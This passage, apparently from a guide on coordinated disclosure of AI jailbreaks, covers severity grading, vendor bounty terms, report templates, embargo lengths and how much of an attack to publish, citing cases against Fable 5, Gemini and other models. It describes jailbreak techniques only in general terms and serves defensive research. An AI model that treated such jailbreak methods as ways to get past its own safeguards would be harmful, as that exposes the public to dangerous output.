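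If Anthropic's comparison is right and other models offered the same help, the Amazon finding would probably receive the lowest grade, CJS-0, under this rule. The government had treated the finding as a reason to restrict two products. A shared scale might have prevented the restrictions, or at least made it clear that the two sides disagreed only about how much the jailbreak added to existing tools.

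Researchers can hold down a jailbreak's score on the discoverability axis by keeping the method confidential, and can raise it by publishing the prompts. This scoring is sensible as a measure of current danger, but the grade at the time of the report may understate the danger after publication. Researchers deciding whether to publish a method should score it as though it were already public.

The draft covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic treats ordinary fraud and scams as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, so a jailbreak that makes a model write letters to cheat pensioners has no obvious place on the scale. Other developers are moving towards a common way of grading cyber jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has released the first version of a severity framework, according to Business Standard's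 *Explained*.

### Whether vendors can fix a jailbreak

Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme partly because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work. An older copy of OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes, similarly describes model safety issues as unsuitable because they aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply, in a parenthesis without figures, that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

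In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's own figure applies to that specific technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a variation designed to avoid it. The new classifier also wrongly flags routine coding and debugging requests more often.

A vendor can also keep a repair in place from one model to the next. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports checking the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and says that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor. This is again a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that old reports remain useful after the model they concerned is no longer in use.

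Good evidence also supports Google's position. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite suggest that many may remain after a vendor blocks one.

The two positions are compatible because vendors can often block a reported technique in days or weeks, but nobody seems to know how to remove the underlying weakness. Google is right that a jailbreak report won't lead to a permanent fix. The report can still be useful, because an attacker who relies on the blocked technique has to find another one, which may take skill or time the attacker lacks.

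Google's argument is stronger against paying for every jailbreak than against accepting reports. A bounty open to all jailbreaks could bring in thousands of slight variations on the same trick, each with a claim for payment. An unpaid form limited to universal jailbreaks on dangerous subjects would avoid most of these, and Anthropic already has one. The draft severity scale takes the opposite approach to Google on jailbreaks that are hard to fix. The lack of an early fix is a reason to raise a jailbreak's grade, which seems right because users remain exposed for longer.

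### When vendors grade their own failures

Whichever scale is used, the vendor usually grades the jailbreak itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have an incentive to play down successful attacks and often grade jailbreaks against private criteria that differ between companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He reports that even with those contacts, the developers dispute how severe its findings are.

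In its biology programme, Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information "based on our sole criteria and discretion", using an internal marking scheme. A participant who thinks the grade is wrong can't show the jailbreak to an outside expert without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic saves at most $35,000 by rejecting a submission, which is trivial for a business of its size. The chance to say that no universal jailbreak has succeeded is probably a stronger temptation to reject one.

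Public disputes are also hard for outsiders to settle. Within days of Fable 5's launch, a security researcher claimed to have broken through its safety controls. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration didn't bypass the model's safety classifiers. Anthropic may well have been right. The classifiers are designed to let some cybersecurity requests through, so an alarming answer doesn't prove that one failed. But only Anthropic can see whether a classifier should have acted.

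It is reasonable for the vendor to do the first assessment. Its staff know how the safeguards work, can check the logs and can repeat the attack without spreading it. Some secrecy is also justified, because publishing a complete marking scheme for biological answers would reveal what a useful answer contains. Vendors of ordinary software also assess reports about their own products, but they can use an established public scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and a finder who disagrees can normally publish after the embargo and let others judge.

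The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale fixes part of the problem. Its criteria are public, and a vendor can't quietly reduce a grade after adding up the scores. However, the vendor still chooses the scores, and a zero for capability gain ends the process regardless of the other three axes. Anthropic based its defence in the Amazon case on capability gain. The scale would be much more trustworthy if someone else ran the comparison with existing tools, or if the vendor published enough detail for others to repeat it.

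Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The vendor could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside clearing house to grade reports for all vendors. Vendors would help write its criteria and fund its bounties, so it wouldn't be fully independent, but no single company could dismiss a finding about its own model. The appeal seems the better place to start, because one vendor could introduce it without waiting for the others.

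Outside graders can make the opposite error and overstate how serious a jailbreak is. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the government imposed export controls over a minor jailbreak. Anthropic responded by suspending both models, which also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 for cyber defence. Researchers can reduce the risk of both errors by sending the same request to two or three weaker models and including the results in their report. This makes it harder for the vendor to dismiss the finding and for others to exaggerate it.

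## Reporting to the vendor, step by step

Once a team has confirmed a jailbreak, it has to decide whether to warn the vendor before publishing. If it does warn the vendor, it needs a contact address, a written report, a publication date and a way to check the fix. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems, offers usable rules for much of this. Its first version is dated 27 August 2026.

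### Deciding whether to give notice

Transluce divides the flaws it finds into two groups. It generally tells the developer about a *security vulnerability* before it tells the public. Such a flaw has to be reproducible and meet three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
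3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce puts only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses in this group, namely universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses in areas such as biology and offensive cybersecurity. It calls most other problems *behavioural flaws*, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to users in distress. It decides how to handle these case by case, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether keeping quiet would help or harm the public.

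If a team finds that a chatbot encourages people to stop taking their medication, there is a good case for publishing at once, because attackers gain nothing from knowing this and users could switch to another product the same day. Publishing a universal jailbreak that gets answers about weapons would help attackers a great deal, and most users could do nothing about it. A jailbreak that makes one product write fraudulent letters is somewhere in between. Transluce would probably treat it as a behavioural flaw and might not give notice. A few weeks' notice still seems right, because it is little trouble for the researchers and the vendor may be able to adjust a filter.

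The third condition is hard to apply to jailbreaks because vendors can often block a reported technique but not remove the underlying weakness. Read strictly, the condition would exclude most jailbreaks, including the universal ones that Transluce explicitly puts in the group. It makes sense only if blocking the technique counts as a fix, and a team that borrows the rule should say so.

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the December 2025 standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it. If researchers publish their rules first instead of deciding each time, a vendor can't accuse them of inventing a harsh deadline for a company they dislike. A university group could post a one-page policy before its first test.

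### Finding someone who will read the report

A researcher may not find an address to report to, since Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of AI vendors. According to Longpre and colleagues, larger developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and many researchers who find AI flaws don't know that OpenAI and Anthropic have reporting routes. The team's FLARE-AI website lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each.

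Of the 12 reporting systems in the team's survey, nine allow public disclosure and only three accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Anonymity may appeal to someone who broke the usage policy to find the flaw, but it offers limited protection because the vendor can search its logs for the account that sent the prompts.

If the official route produces no answer, the remaining option is to contact an employee directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach contacts on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, which most researchers can't do. Researchers without contacts can look for staff addresses on the company's research papers. The first message should name the product, say how serious the problem is and ask for a secure way to send the rest. It shouldn't contain the jailbreak, because the sender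 doesn't yet know who else reads that inbox.

### Non-disclosure agreements in bounty programmes

The private biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks, but participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. This is sensible, because if a participant published a working jailbreak before the vendor had blocked it, others could use it to get dangerous instructions. Participants may also see the vendor's test questions, which show what the vendor considers most dangerous.

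Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that purpose but think the agreements go much further than it requires. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's cover jailbreaks it has already fixed. They say neither agreement clearly allows a participant to warn a second vendor whose model has the same weakness, and that the restrictions can keep a finding from governments indefinitely. In older practice, a finder said nothing publicly for a few months but could tell other affected parties privately. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement to report a fault when they may not be paid.

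The objection about other vendors depends on one reading of the terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous. They don't describe a case in which a vendor refused to let a participant warn another vendor. But a participant who has to ask the first vendor before warning its competitor is in a difficult situation, particularly if the answer takes weeks.

A vendor could reply that nobody has to join its reward program, and that it pays researchers partly for their silence. That is a reasonable reply if there is another way to report. Someone with a universal biological jailbreak of an Anthropic model can use the company's public form, and OpenAI has a general form for reporting content, but using either form means giving up the reward. The vendor could also argue, correctly, that a jailbreak is more likely to leak if another company hears about it, but that company's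 customers are exposed whether or not anyone warns it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful outputs and full prompts secret, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected vendors. Participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This seems about right, because keeping a working prompt secret protects the public, but hiding that a flaw existed after it has been repaired mostly protects the vendor's reputation. Anthropic already runs its cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement.

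Until the terms change, researchers should ask for these exceptions in writing before they sign. A team that has already found a jailbreak and intends to publish should report it outside the programme, because submitting it there may bring the finding under the agreement. Transluce faces the same problem when a developer gives it privileged access. In its policy, it promises to keep to the spirit of its normal rules as far as it can when a binding agreement prevents it from following them.

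### Writing the report

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, gives the times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. They also want figures for how often the bad output appears. With a few additions, a report on an invented jailbreak might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
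|---|---|
| System | Model and dated version, through the programming interface, with reasoning on and tools off |
| Time and place | 9 to 11 March, from an account in Canada |
| Flaw | One method gets answers to forbidden questions in biology and cybersecurity |
| Steps to reproduce | Full prompts and settings, sent through a secure channel |
| Frequency | 41 of 50 requests under attack and 1 of 50 without it, one attempt each, checked by a person |
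| Rules broken | The two clauses of the usage policy that forbid such answers |
| Severity | Two older models gave much less useful answers to the same requests |
| Other vendors | The method also works on one competitor's model, and the team wrote to that company the same day |
| Publication | Planned for 10 May, 60 days after this report |

The jailbreak's success rate matters because the vendor's engineer will start by trying the prompt. If it works 20% of the time, the first try will probably be refused, and the engineer may close the report. If the tries are independent, the engineer needs 14 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. A report on an unreliable jailbreak should therefore suggest how many times to try the prompt.

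Researchers should state when they plan to publish, even if the form has no field for it. The organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for deciding what to deal with first, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms collect it. The forms also vary in length, from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. If a form is too short, the team can attach its own document.

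### Warning every affected vendor

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a report to one of them protects only that company's customers unless the company shares it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which the industry body's member firms share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks. Outsiders can't see how much the firms use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for that information to be public. A finder who relies on it is assuming that the first vendor will pass the warning on and that every affected company is a member.

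Writing to each vendor directly is safer. Under its policy, Transluce may warn companies that host the affected model, as well as other developers when it "reasonably" believes a vulnerability may carry over to their systems. The team therefore doesn't need to run the full attack on every product. One or two confirmed successes are enough for a warning. If even that would seriously breach another vendor's terms, the team can describe the problem and let the vendor test for it.

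The team should notify all the vendors on the same day and give them the same publication date. If one vendor hears a month earlier, its fix may reveal the technique to attackers before the other vendors know about it. However, a shared date means that one slow vendor can delay publication. The team can limit such delays by refusing to extend the date for a vendor that shows no sign of working on a fix.

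#### FLARE-AI

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that writing to a dozen companies could take a day or more. They released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 to reduce that work to one form. Longpre and colleagues designed it after surveying 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and the bodies that coordinate responses.

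The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the product and the flaw. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing.

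Researchers can report a jailbreak to CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports go into VINCE, the platform the centre also uses for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Experts from the centre and the university's AI security response team review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with businesses that build on their models. They can also issue a public identifier for the flaw, which most jailbreaks never receive.

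At its release, FLARE-AI did much less than this design suggests. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. The team had also asked security researchers to test early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, but nobody has yet shown that the system gets flaws fixed faster. FLARE-AI is already useful for preparing a report on a jailbreak that affects several vendors, but researchers should still check which companies received the report and write to the others themselves.

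Collecting flaw reports in one place also creates a target for attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Sending reports without storing them centrally reduces that danger, but each recipient still holds a copy. For a very serious jailbreak, it would be sensible to share a general description widely but send the full prompts only to vendors that confirm a secure contact.

### What finders heard back

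Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University found a jailbreak that worked, to varying degrees, on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. His paper, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), gives the dates of his reports and the replies. The table also includes Barton-Cooper's report to xAI.

| Company | Route and date | Response, according to the finder |
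|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User-safety email address, April 2026 and again on 20 May | No meaningful feedback |
| Anthropic | Emails to individual safety researchers | One replied, received a detailed report and promised to pass it on |
| OpenAI | Content form, 20 May 2026 | Replies within days; support staff passed the findings to the responsible teams |
| Google | Reporting tool inside Gemini, twice on 20 May 2026 | None |
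| xAI | Safety email address, October 2025 | An automated reply |

These accounts come from the people who found the jailbreaks, and the companies might describe events differently. A company can read a report and block the jailbreak without ever replying. The friendly replies from OpenAI's support staff show that someone received the report, but not that anyone fixed the model.

The choice of channel may explain some of the silence. The tool inside Gemini is meant for single bad answers and sends no acknowledgement. Rivasseau writes that he found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. Anthropic has a public form for universal biological jailbreaks, though it may not have been available, or easy to find, when he looked. The xAI case is harder to excuse because Barton-Cooper used the address the company gives for problems with its models.

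*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) mentions an earlier academic case in which even major providers were slow to respond. All this evidence comes from only a handful of accounts, and people whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write one. But the accounts show that a well-documented report can disappear at a large company, so a team should plan for that.

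Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some vendors may have a legal reason not to answer. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of the risks its models pose could later help people who sue it for negligence. This may be a factor, but there is no direct evidence that it explains any of the cases above, and a vendor with too few staff to handle reports would also fail to answer.

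Finders can decide in advance how to follow up if the vendor does not reply. For example, they might resend the report after one week, contact named staff after two and bring in CERT/CC after three. They should still count the time to publication from the first report to an official address, because otherwise a vendor could delay publication just by not replying.

### How long to wait

For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce generally won't delay publication for more than 60 days after telling the developer. It may agree to a longer embargo if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before they published. Ninety days is also the usual confidentiality period in the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

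A longer embargo gives the vendor more time, but it also gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Suppose they do so at a constant rate of λ a month. The chance that at least one has found it after T months is

P(T) = 1 − e^(−λT)

With λ = 0.1, the chance is 18% after two months and 26% after three. The table lists these figures alongside invented ones for how quickly the vendor works.

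| Embargo | Attackers have found the flaw themselves | Vendor has fixed it | Team publishes an unfixed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 months | 18% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 months | 26% | 85% | 15% |
| 6 months | 45% | 90% | 10% |

Waiting a third month adds 8 percentage points to the chance that attackers find the flaw and takes 10 points off the chance of publishing before it is fixed. Waiting from three months to six adds another 19 points to the first chance but takes only 5 off the second, so on these numbers most of the benefit of waiting comes early.

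However, the harms in the two columns aren't equal. An attacker who finds a jailbreak independently may keep it private, while publishing the method makes it available to everyone. Publishing doesn't take the jailbreak away from attackers who already have it. It protects people only if customers can act on the information or the vendor works faster as a result.

The right embargo length depends mainly on whether a deadline changes the vendor's behaviour. If the vendor would take just as long whatever the deadline, a longer embargo is safer, provided a fix is likely to arrive. But suppose a 60-day deadline led the vendor to fix 85% of flaws within two months instead of 75%. The team would then publish an unfixed flaw no more often than with a 90-day embargo, and attackers would have a month less to find a flaw that still worked.

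The rate of 0.1 a month may also be far too low for a simple jailbreak that combines public techniques, since anyone can try those. At a rate of 0.5 a month, the chance of independent discovery is 63% after two months and 78% after three, so a long embargo stops few determined attackers from finding the flaw. It may still keep the flaw from people who would only copy a published method.

For a closed model, 60 days looks like a reasonable default embargo. Customers don't have to install a fix, and Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the Fable 5 jailbreak, though a fix may take longer without government pressure. A vendor that can show it is retraining the model has a good claim to another month. Longpre and Appel would prefer to have a new Disclosure Coordination Center set the embargo for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time. Researchers would then not have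 to judge the vendor's reasons for delay on their own.

### Vendors that don't cooperate

Transluce may withhold advance notice from companies that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This protects the researchers, since a vendor that learns about a study early has time to close accounts or send legal threats. It also gives vendors a reason to improve their policies.

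The exception could apply very widely, though, because a strict evaluator could argue that most of the industry still lacks an adequate safe harbour. And if a team publishes a serious jailbreak without warning because the vendor is hostile, much of the harm may fall on people who have never used the product and had no say in the vendor's policies.

Because the wording is "may", Transluce can still give notice, and for a dangerous jailbreak it usually should. A team that fears retaliation can report through CERT/CC, which accepts anonymous reports, or ask a lawyer to write on its behalf. Skipping notice is much easier to justify for a behavioural flaw, because publishing it helps attackers little and gives users information they need.

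### Retesting after the fix

When a vendor says it has fixed a jailbreak, the researchers should retest it with the same requests and settings. They should also try a few variations that the vendor hasn't seen, because a filter may recognise only the examples in the report. Transluce sometimes holds back some of its attack prompts for this reason. This leaves the vendor with fewer examples to work from, so researchers should hold back only a small part and hand it over once the test is complete.

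A short retest can miss a jailbreak that still works. If a jailbreak fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 45% after five failures and 6% after 50. The extra attempts needn't produce much dangerous text, because the team can stop at the first confirmed success and tell the vendor that the fix is incomplete. By this point the team also has a contact at the company whom it can ask for permission to run the test.

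A researcher who gets no reply from the vendor can't easily tell what has changed. On 5 June 2026 Rivasseau noticed that Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter, less detailed answers to his attack. Four days later Anthropic released Fable 5, which rejects attempts to switch off its step-by-step reasoning. He had recommended compulsory reasoning to Anthropic as the easiest way to stop the attack, and writes that he would like to believe his report played a role, but Anthropic could have made the change for other reasons. His main tests used only five samples per model, too few to detect a modest improvement. A safer new model also doesn't protect customers still using an older one.

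### Publishing

Before publication, the team should send each vendor a draft and allow a week or two for corrections. SecureBio, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum that tests models for biological risks, applies AEF-1 in a way that outside researchers could copy. It shows developers its reports in advance, and they can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details, which it identifies by checking a reference set called BioTIER, consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. It tells readers whether what it removed materially affects the conclusions.

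A team that used an ordinary account has seen very little confidential information, so it has less reason to accept cuts the vendor asks for than SecureBio, which works with the developers' consent and may know some of their secrets. The team should correct factual errors, such as the wrong model version, and can print the vendor's objection if they disagree about how serious the flaw is.

Sharing the draft also lets the vendor add its side. The vendor may have blocked the jailbreak weeks earlier without telling anyone, or may have no record of the report. The paper should then give the date of each report, the channel, any reply and the retest result. Rivasseau's list of dates shows that OpenAI answered within days and that the Google reports went through the tool inside the product. A sentence saying only that the authors "followed responsible disclosure" would have left out both facts.

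The last decision before publication is how much of the method to include. Rivasseau is withholding his code until it no longer works and the companies have protections in place. If a vendor hasn't replied or a retest shows that the jailbreak still works, the team can publish on the announced date but should leave out more of the method than it would after a successful fix.

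## What to publish and what to hold back

Researchers can publish a jailbreak's success rate, which is mostly what customers need when choosing a product, and withhold the prompts, which attackers want. If they instead make a single decision about the whole paper, they will either help attackers more than necessary or hide results that customers could have used.

### The parts of a release

| Part | Who gains from it | What replication loses without it | Does a vendor's fix remove the danger? |
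|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Customers, other vendors, governments | Nobody knows there is anything to check | Mostly |
| Success rate | Customers and other researchers | Others have no figure to compare with theirs | Mostly, since the rate then describes an old product |
| Vendor and model names | Customers, and attackers choosing a target | Others don't know what to test | For that vendor only |
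| General method | People who build filters, other vendors, some attackers | Others have to guess what the attack was | Partly, because variations may still work |
| Working prompts | Attackers most of all | Exact repetition | On a closed model, if the fix holds |
| Attack code | Researchers testing new models, attackers working at scale | Large reruns and checks for bugs | Often not, because it can write new prompts |
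| Harmful outputs | Anyone who wanted the answer | A check on the judge's verdicts | No |

Harmful outputs are the easiest material to decide to hold back, because correct instructions for a nerve agent stay correct whatever the vendor later does to the model. Without these outputs, readers can't check whether the answers the judge flagged were really harmful. Authors can make up for much of this by publishing the human labels without the labelled text, and by printing answers to mild requests, such as the one for a threatening letter to an invented neighbour.

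Authors need to sort their code by what it does before deciding what to release. A program that writes new jailbreak prompts is probably more dangerous than a list of prompts, since a user can run it again after the vendor has blocked the first batch. Code that scores answers and calculates the success rate doesn't attack anything, so authors can nearly always release it. Code that nobody meant as an attack needs checking too. A tool that gets models to write realistic examples of bad behaviour, so that a team can train a monitor on them, might take only a few hours to turn into a jailbreak.

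The general method is the hardest part to judge, because some descriptions of it are nearly as useful to an attacker as the prompt itself. In its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the full discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. Authors can test their description by giving it to a colleague who hasn't seen the prompts and timing how long they take to rebuild the attack, preferably on an open-weight model. If the colleague succeeds within an afternoon, publishing the description amounts to publishing the prompt. A paper can still report the effect of each ingredient by numbering the ingredients instead of naming them. Readers then learn, for example, that removing one of six ingredients stops the attack on most models, but not what that ingredient is.

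Naming the tested models helps attackers a little. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a jailbreak tutorial on a criminal forum told readers which other models to use when Claude refused a request, so attackers already compare products. But anyone with a few accounts can make that comparison in an hour, and customers can't act on a result if the paper calls the product "Model B".

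Even the news that a jailbreak exists can have large effects. The US government suspended access to Fable 5 over what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers who announce a jailbreak should therefore state how broadly it works and on which subjects, since readers may otherwise think it more serious than it is.

Readers may also not know whether to believe a jailbreak claim if the prompts are kept secret. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic disputed the claim. A finder who wants to keep the prompts secret can avoid such a dispute by asking a third party, such as a government testing institute, to run them and publicly confirm that they work.

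### Release arrangements and how they fail

In a *full release*, researchers put everything in a public repository, so anyone can rerun the attack. They can't undo this, because copies survive after they delete the original. The scientific benefit also fades quickly, because vendors can train on published prompts. A later model may refuse those exact prompts but still comply with slight variations, and a researcher who reuses the old list will then conclude that the model is safer than it is. If the vendor has changed the product, a failed rerun also doesn't show that the original paper was wrong.

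*Redacted examples* show readers what the attack looked like with the dangerous parts removed. The usual mistake is to remove too little. A language model may be able to fill a gap in a prompt, and the headings and layout of a redacted answer can reveal what the prompt asked for. The removed text can also remain elsewhere, for example in earlier versions stored in a code repository or in the source files that some preprint servers publish with the paper. Redacting too much is safer, but readers then learn nothing useful from the example, and it might as well be left out.

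*Access on request* means that people write to the authors, explain who they are and why they want the material, and receive it if the authors approve. How well this protects the material depends on how carefully the authors check requests. If they only require a university email address, any student there can get the material, as can former students who kept their accounts and anyone who has stolen a password. The authors also can't tell from an address what the person plans to do. This requirement also excludes independent researchers, who find some of the most serious jailbreaks.

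Each approved request adds another copy that could leak. If each of n recipients independently has a chance q of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the prompts, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with 50. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with each recipient, which is a good reason to keep the list short. It is better still for the researchers to run the prompts for the requester and send back only the results, which avoids creating another copy. That takes staff time, and requests may go unanswered once the doctoral student who handled them has left.

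In a *delayed release*, the prompts or code come out after the paper. Releasing them only once they stop working, as Rivasseau requires for his code, is safer than setting a fixed date, because the jailbreak may still work on that date. But they may never stop working, or nobody may check. Authors can combine the two approaches by naming a date on which they will retest the jailbreak and announce whether they will release the prompts or code.

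Some researchers, including those at Transluce, hold back a few prompts so that they can test a fix. Suppose a team has 40 working prompts, releases 30 chosen at random and keeps ten. If the vendor's fix stops all 30 but six of the ten still work, the vendor has blocked those particular prompts but not the technique. The random choice matters because some of the team's ten strongest prompts might survive even a good fix. Ten is also a small sample, so even if all ten fail, the technique's true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

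This arrangement is weaker with closed models because every prompt a team sends in the original experiment passes through the vendor's servers, so the vendor may already have the "secret" ones in its logs. A team that wants a clean test should write some prompts that it doesn't send to that vendor until after the fix. It can use each of these for only one clean test.

### The conflict with open-science rules

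Other scientists can't check a result if its authors withhold the materials, and conferences have become stricter about this. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for its security symposium, one of the main conferences in the field, requires authors to share their artifacts (data, scripts, programs and source code) when they submit the paper. Each paper needs an appendix of up to one page, titled "Open Science", that lists everything needed to evaluate its contribution and explains how reviewers can get it. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, on the website for its artifact review, says that authors who don't share their artifacts publicly and permanently face immediate rejection, even if the conference has conditionally accepted the paper.

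Read alone, that page would seem to rule out most careful jailbreak papers, but the call for papers allows exceptions if the authors explain them. It gives three examples of acceptable reasons:

- licensing restrictions
- preventing the hostile use of attack methods "before defenses are deployed"
- preventing harm connected with the people studied

The second reason covers most withheld jailbreak prompts, but its wording implies a time limit. Once a vendor has deployed a working defence, the authors need another reason to keep the prompts secret. They might have one if the prompts still work on another vendor's model. A defence doesn't make harmful outputs any safer to publish, so authors who withhold them should say that instead of relying on an exception that will expire. The three reasons are only examples, and authors can argue for others.

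Saying that the artifacts are dangerous is a poor justification for withholding all of them, because some usually aren't. In most studies the authors can share the settings, the dates, the verdict on every attempt, the human labels and the judge's code. Another team can then recalculate the success rate and correct it for the judge's errors, though it can't repeat the attack. The appendix might explain the decision to withhold the prompts this way: "Two of the three affected vendors have not deployed a defence. We will retest on 1 December and release the prompts if they no longer work on any of the three products."

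The USENIX call makes acceptance conditional on the "continued public availability" of any artifacts provided at submission. A team that uploads its working prompts only to help the reviewers may therefore be committing itself to publishing them permanently. The call doesn't describe a way to give reviewers confidential access, so a team that wants this should ask the programme chairs before submitting.

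Authors can also ask USENIX to delay the paper itself. Papers from the first submission round for 2026 were due to go online after the January deadline for final versions, but authors could request an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August. That is about seven extra months, which should be enough for most fixes on closed models. Even with an embargo, authors still have to share their artifacts at submission or justify withholding them.

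USENIX also tells authors and reviewers that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish finished research. This should rarely apply to jailbreak studies, because a paper that leaves out the prompts, the attack code and the harmful outputs will seldom be dangerous enough to withhold.

### Jailbreaks that also work on open-weight models

When a jailbreak works on an open-weight model, the developer can strengthen the next release, and companies that host the model can add filters. But someone running an old copy at home can use the jailbreak for as long as they keep the file.

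Before releasing prompts, a team should therefore try them on several of the strongest open-weight models, since Lin and colleagues' results varied widely between model families. If the prompts work, the team should decide whether to publish them as though no fix will ever come, because delaying publication won't protect anyone from the copies of the models that already exist. Similarly, Transluce says it may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, such as specifics that enable someone to produce dangerous weapons materials, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

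Computer security has a precedent for publishing an exploit even when the vendor can't fix the flaw. In June 2026 the research firm Paradigm Shift released working exploit code for a flaw in the startup code of two Apple chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026). Apple builds that code into the chip, so no software update can repair the affected phones, which range from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 series. The firm told Apple first and coordinated the disclosure with it.

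The comparison gives only weak support for publishing jailbreak prompts. The owner of an affected iPhone can read about the exploit in the news and buy a newer phone. The exploit also works over USB, so an attacker presumably needs the phone in hand. People at risk from a jailbroken open-weight model can't protect themselves by replacing the model, because the copy belongs to the attacker.

A better argument that these prompts add little danger is that attackers have a more dependable option in unrestricted open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that the security company Sophos found on a criminal forum in August. Its sellers market it as an alternative to jailbreaking. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that they built it on Qwen, Alibaba's openly available family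 of models. Sophos asked the cheapest version, listed at $22 a month on the service's website, for a simple program to control someone else's computer. It supplied source code, which Sophos didn't run. A service like this can keep working after a vendor patches a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude.

A jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model adds almost nothing if people can already download an uncensored version of the model. The prompt matters more when the model is new and unusually capable and nobody has released an uncensored version yet. Authors should check whether one exists for each model, and should withhold the outputs either way.

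### The case for publishing everything and the case for restraint

The argument for full publication that comes from software security is weaker when the model is closed. Anthropic writes that the security community has long considered responsible public disclosure a net benefit, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. But thousands of customers may need the details of an ordinary software flaw to find and repair their own systems, whereas the vendor of a closed model makes the main repair and can receive the prompts privately. Businesses that run their own filters do benefit from seeing real attacks, but researchers can share the prompts with them without making them public.

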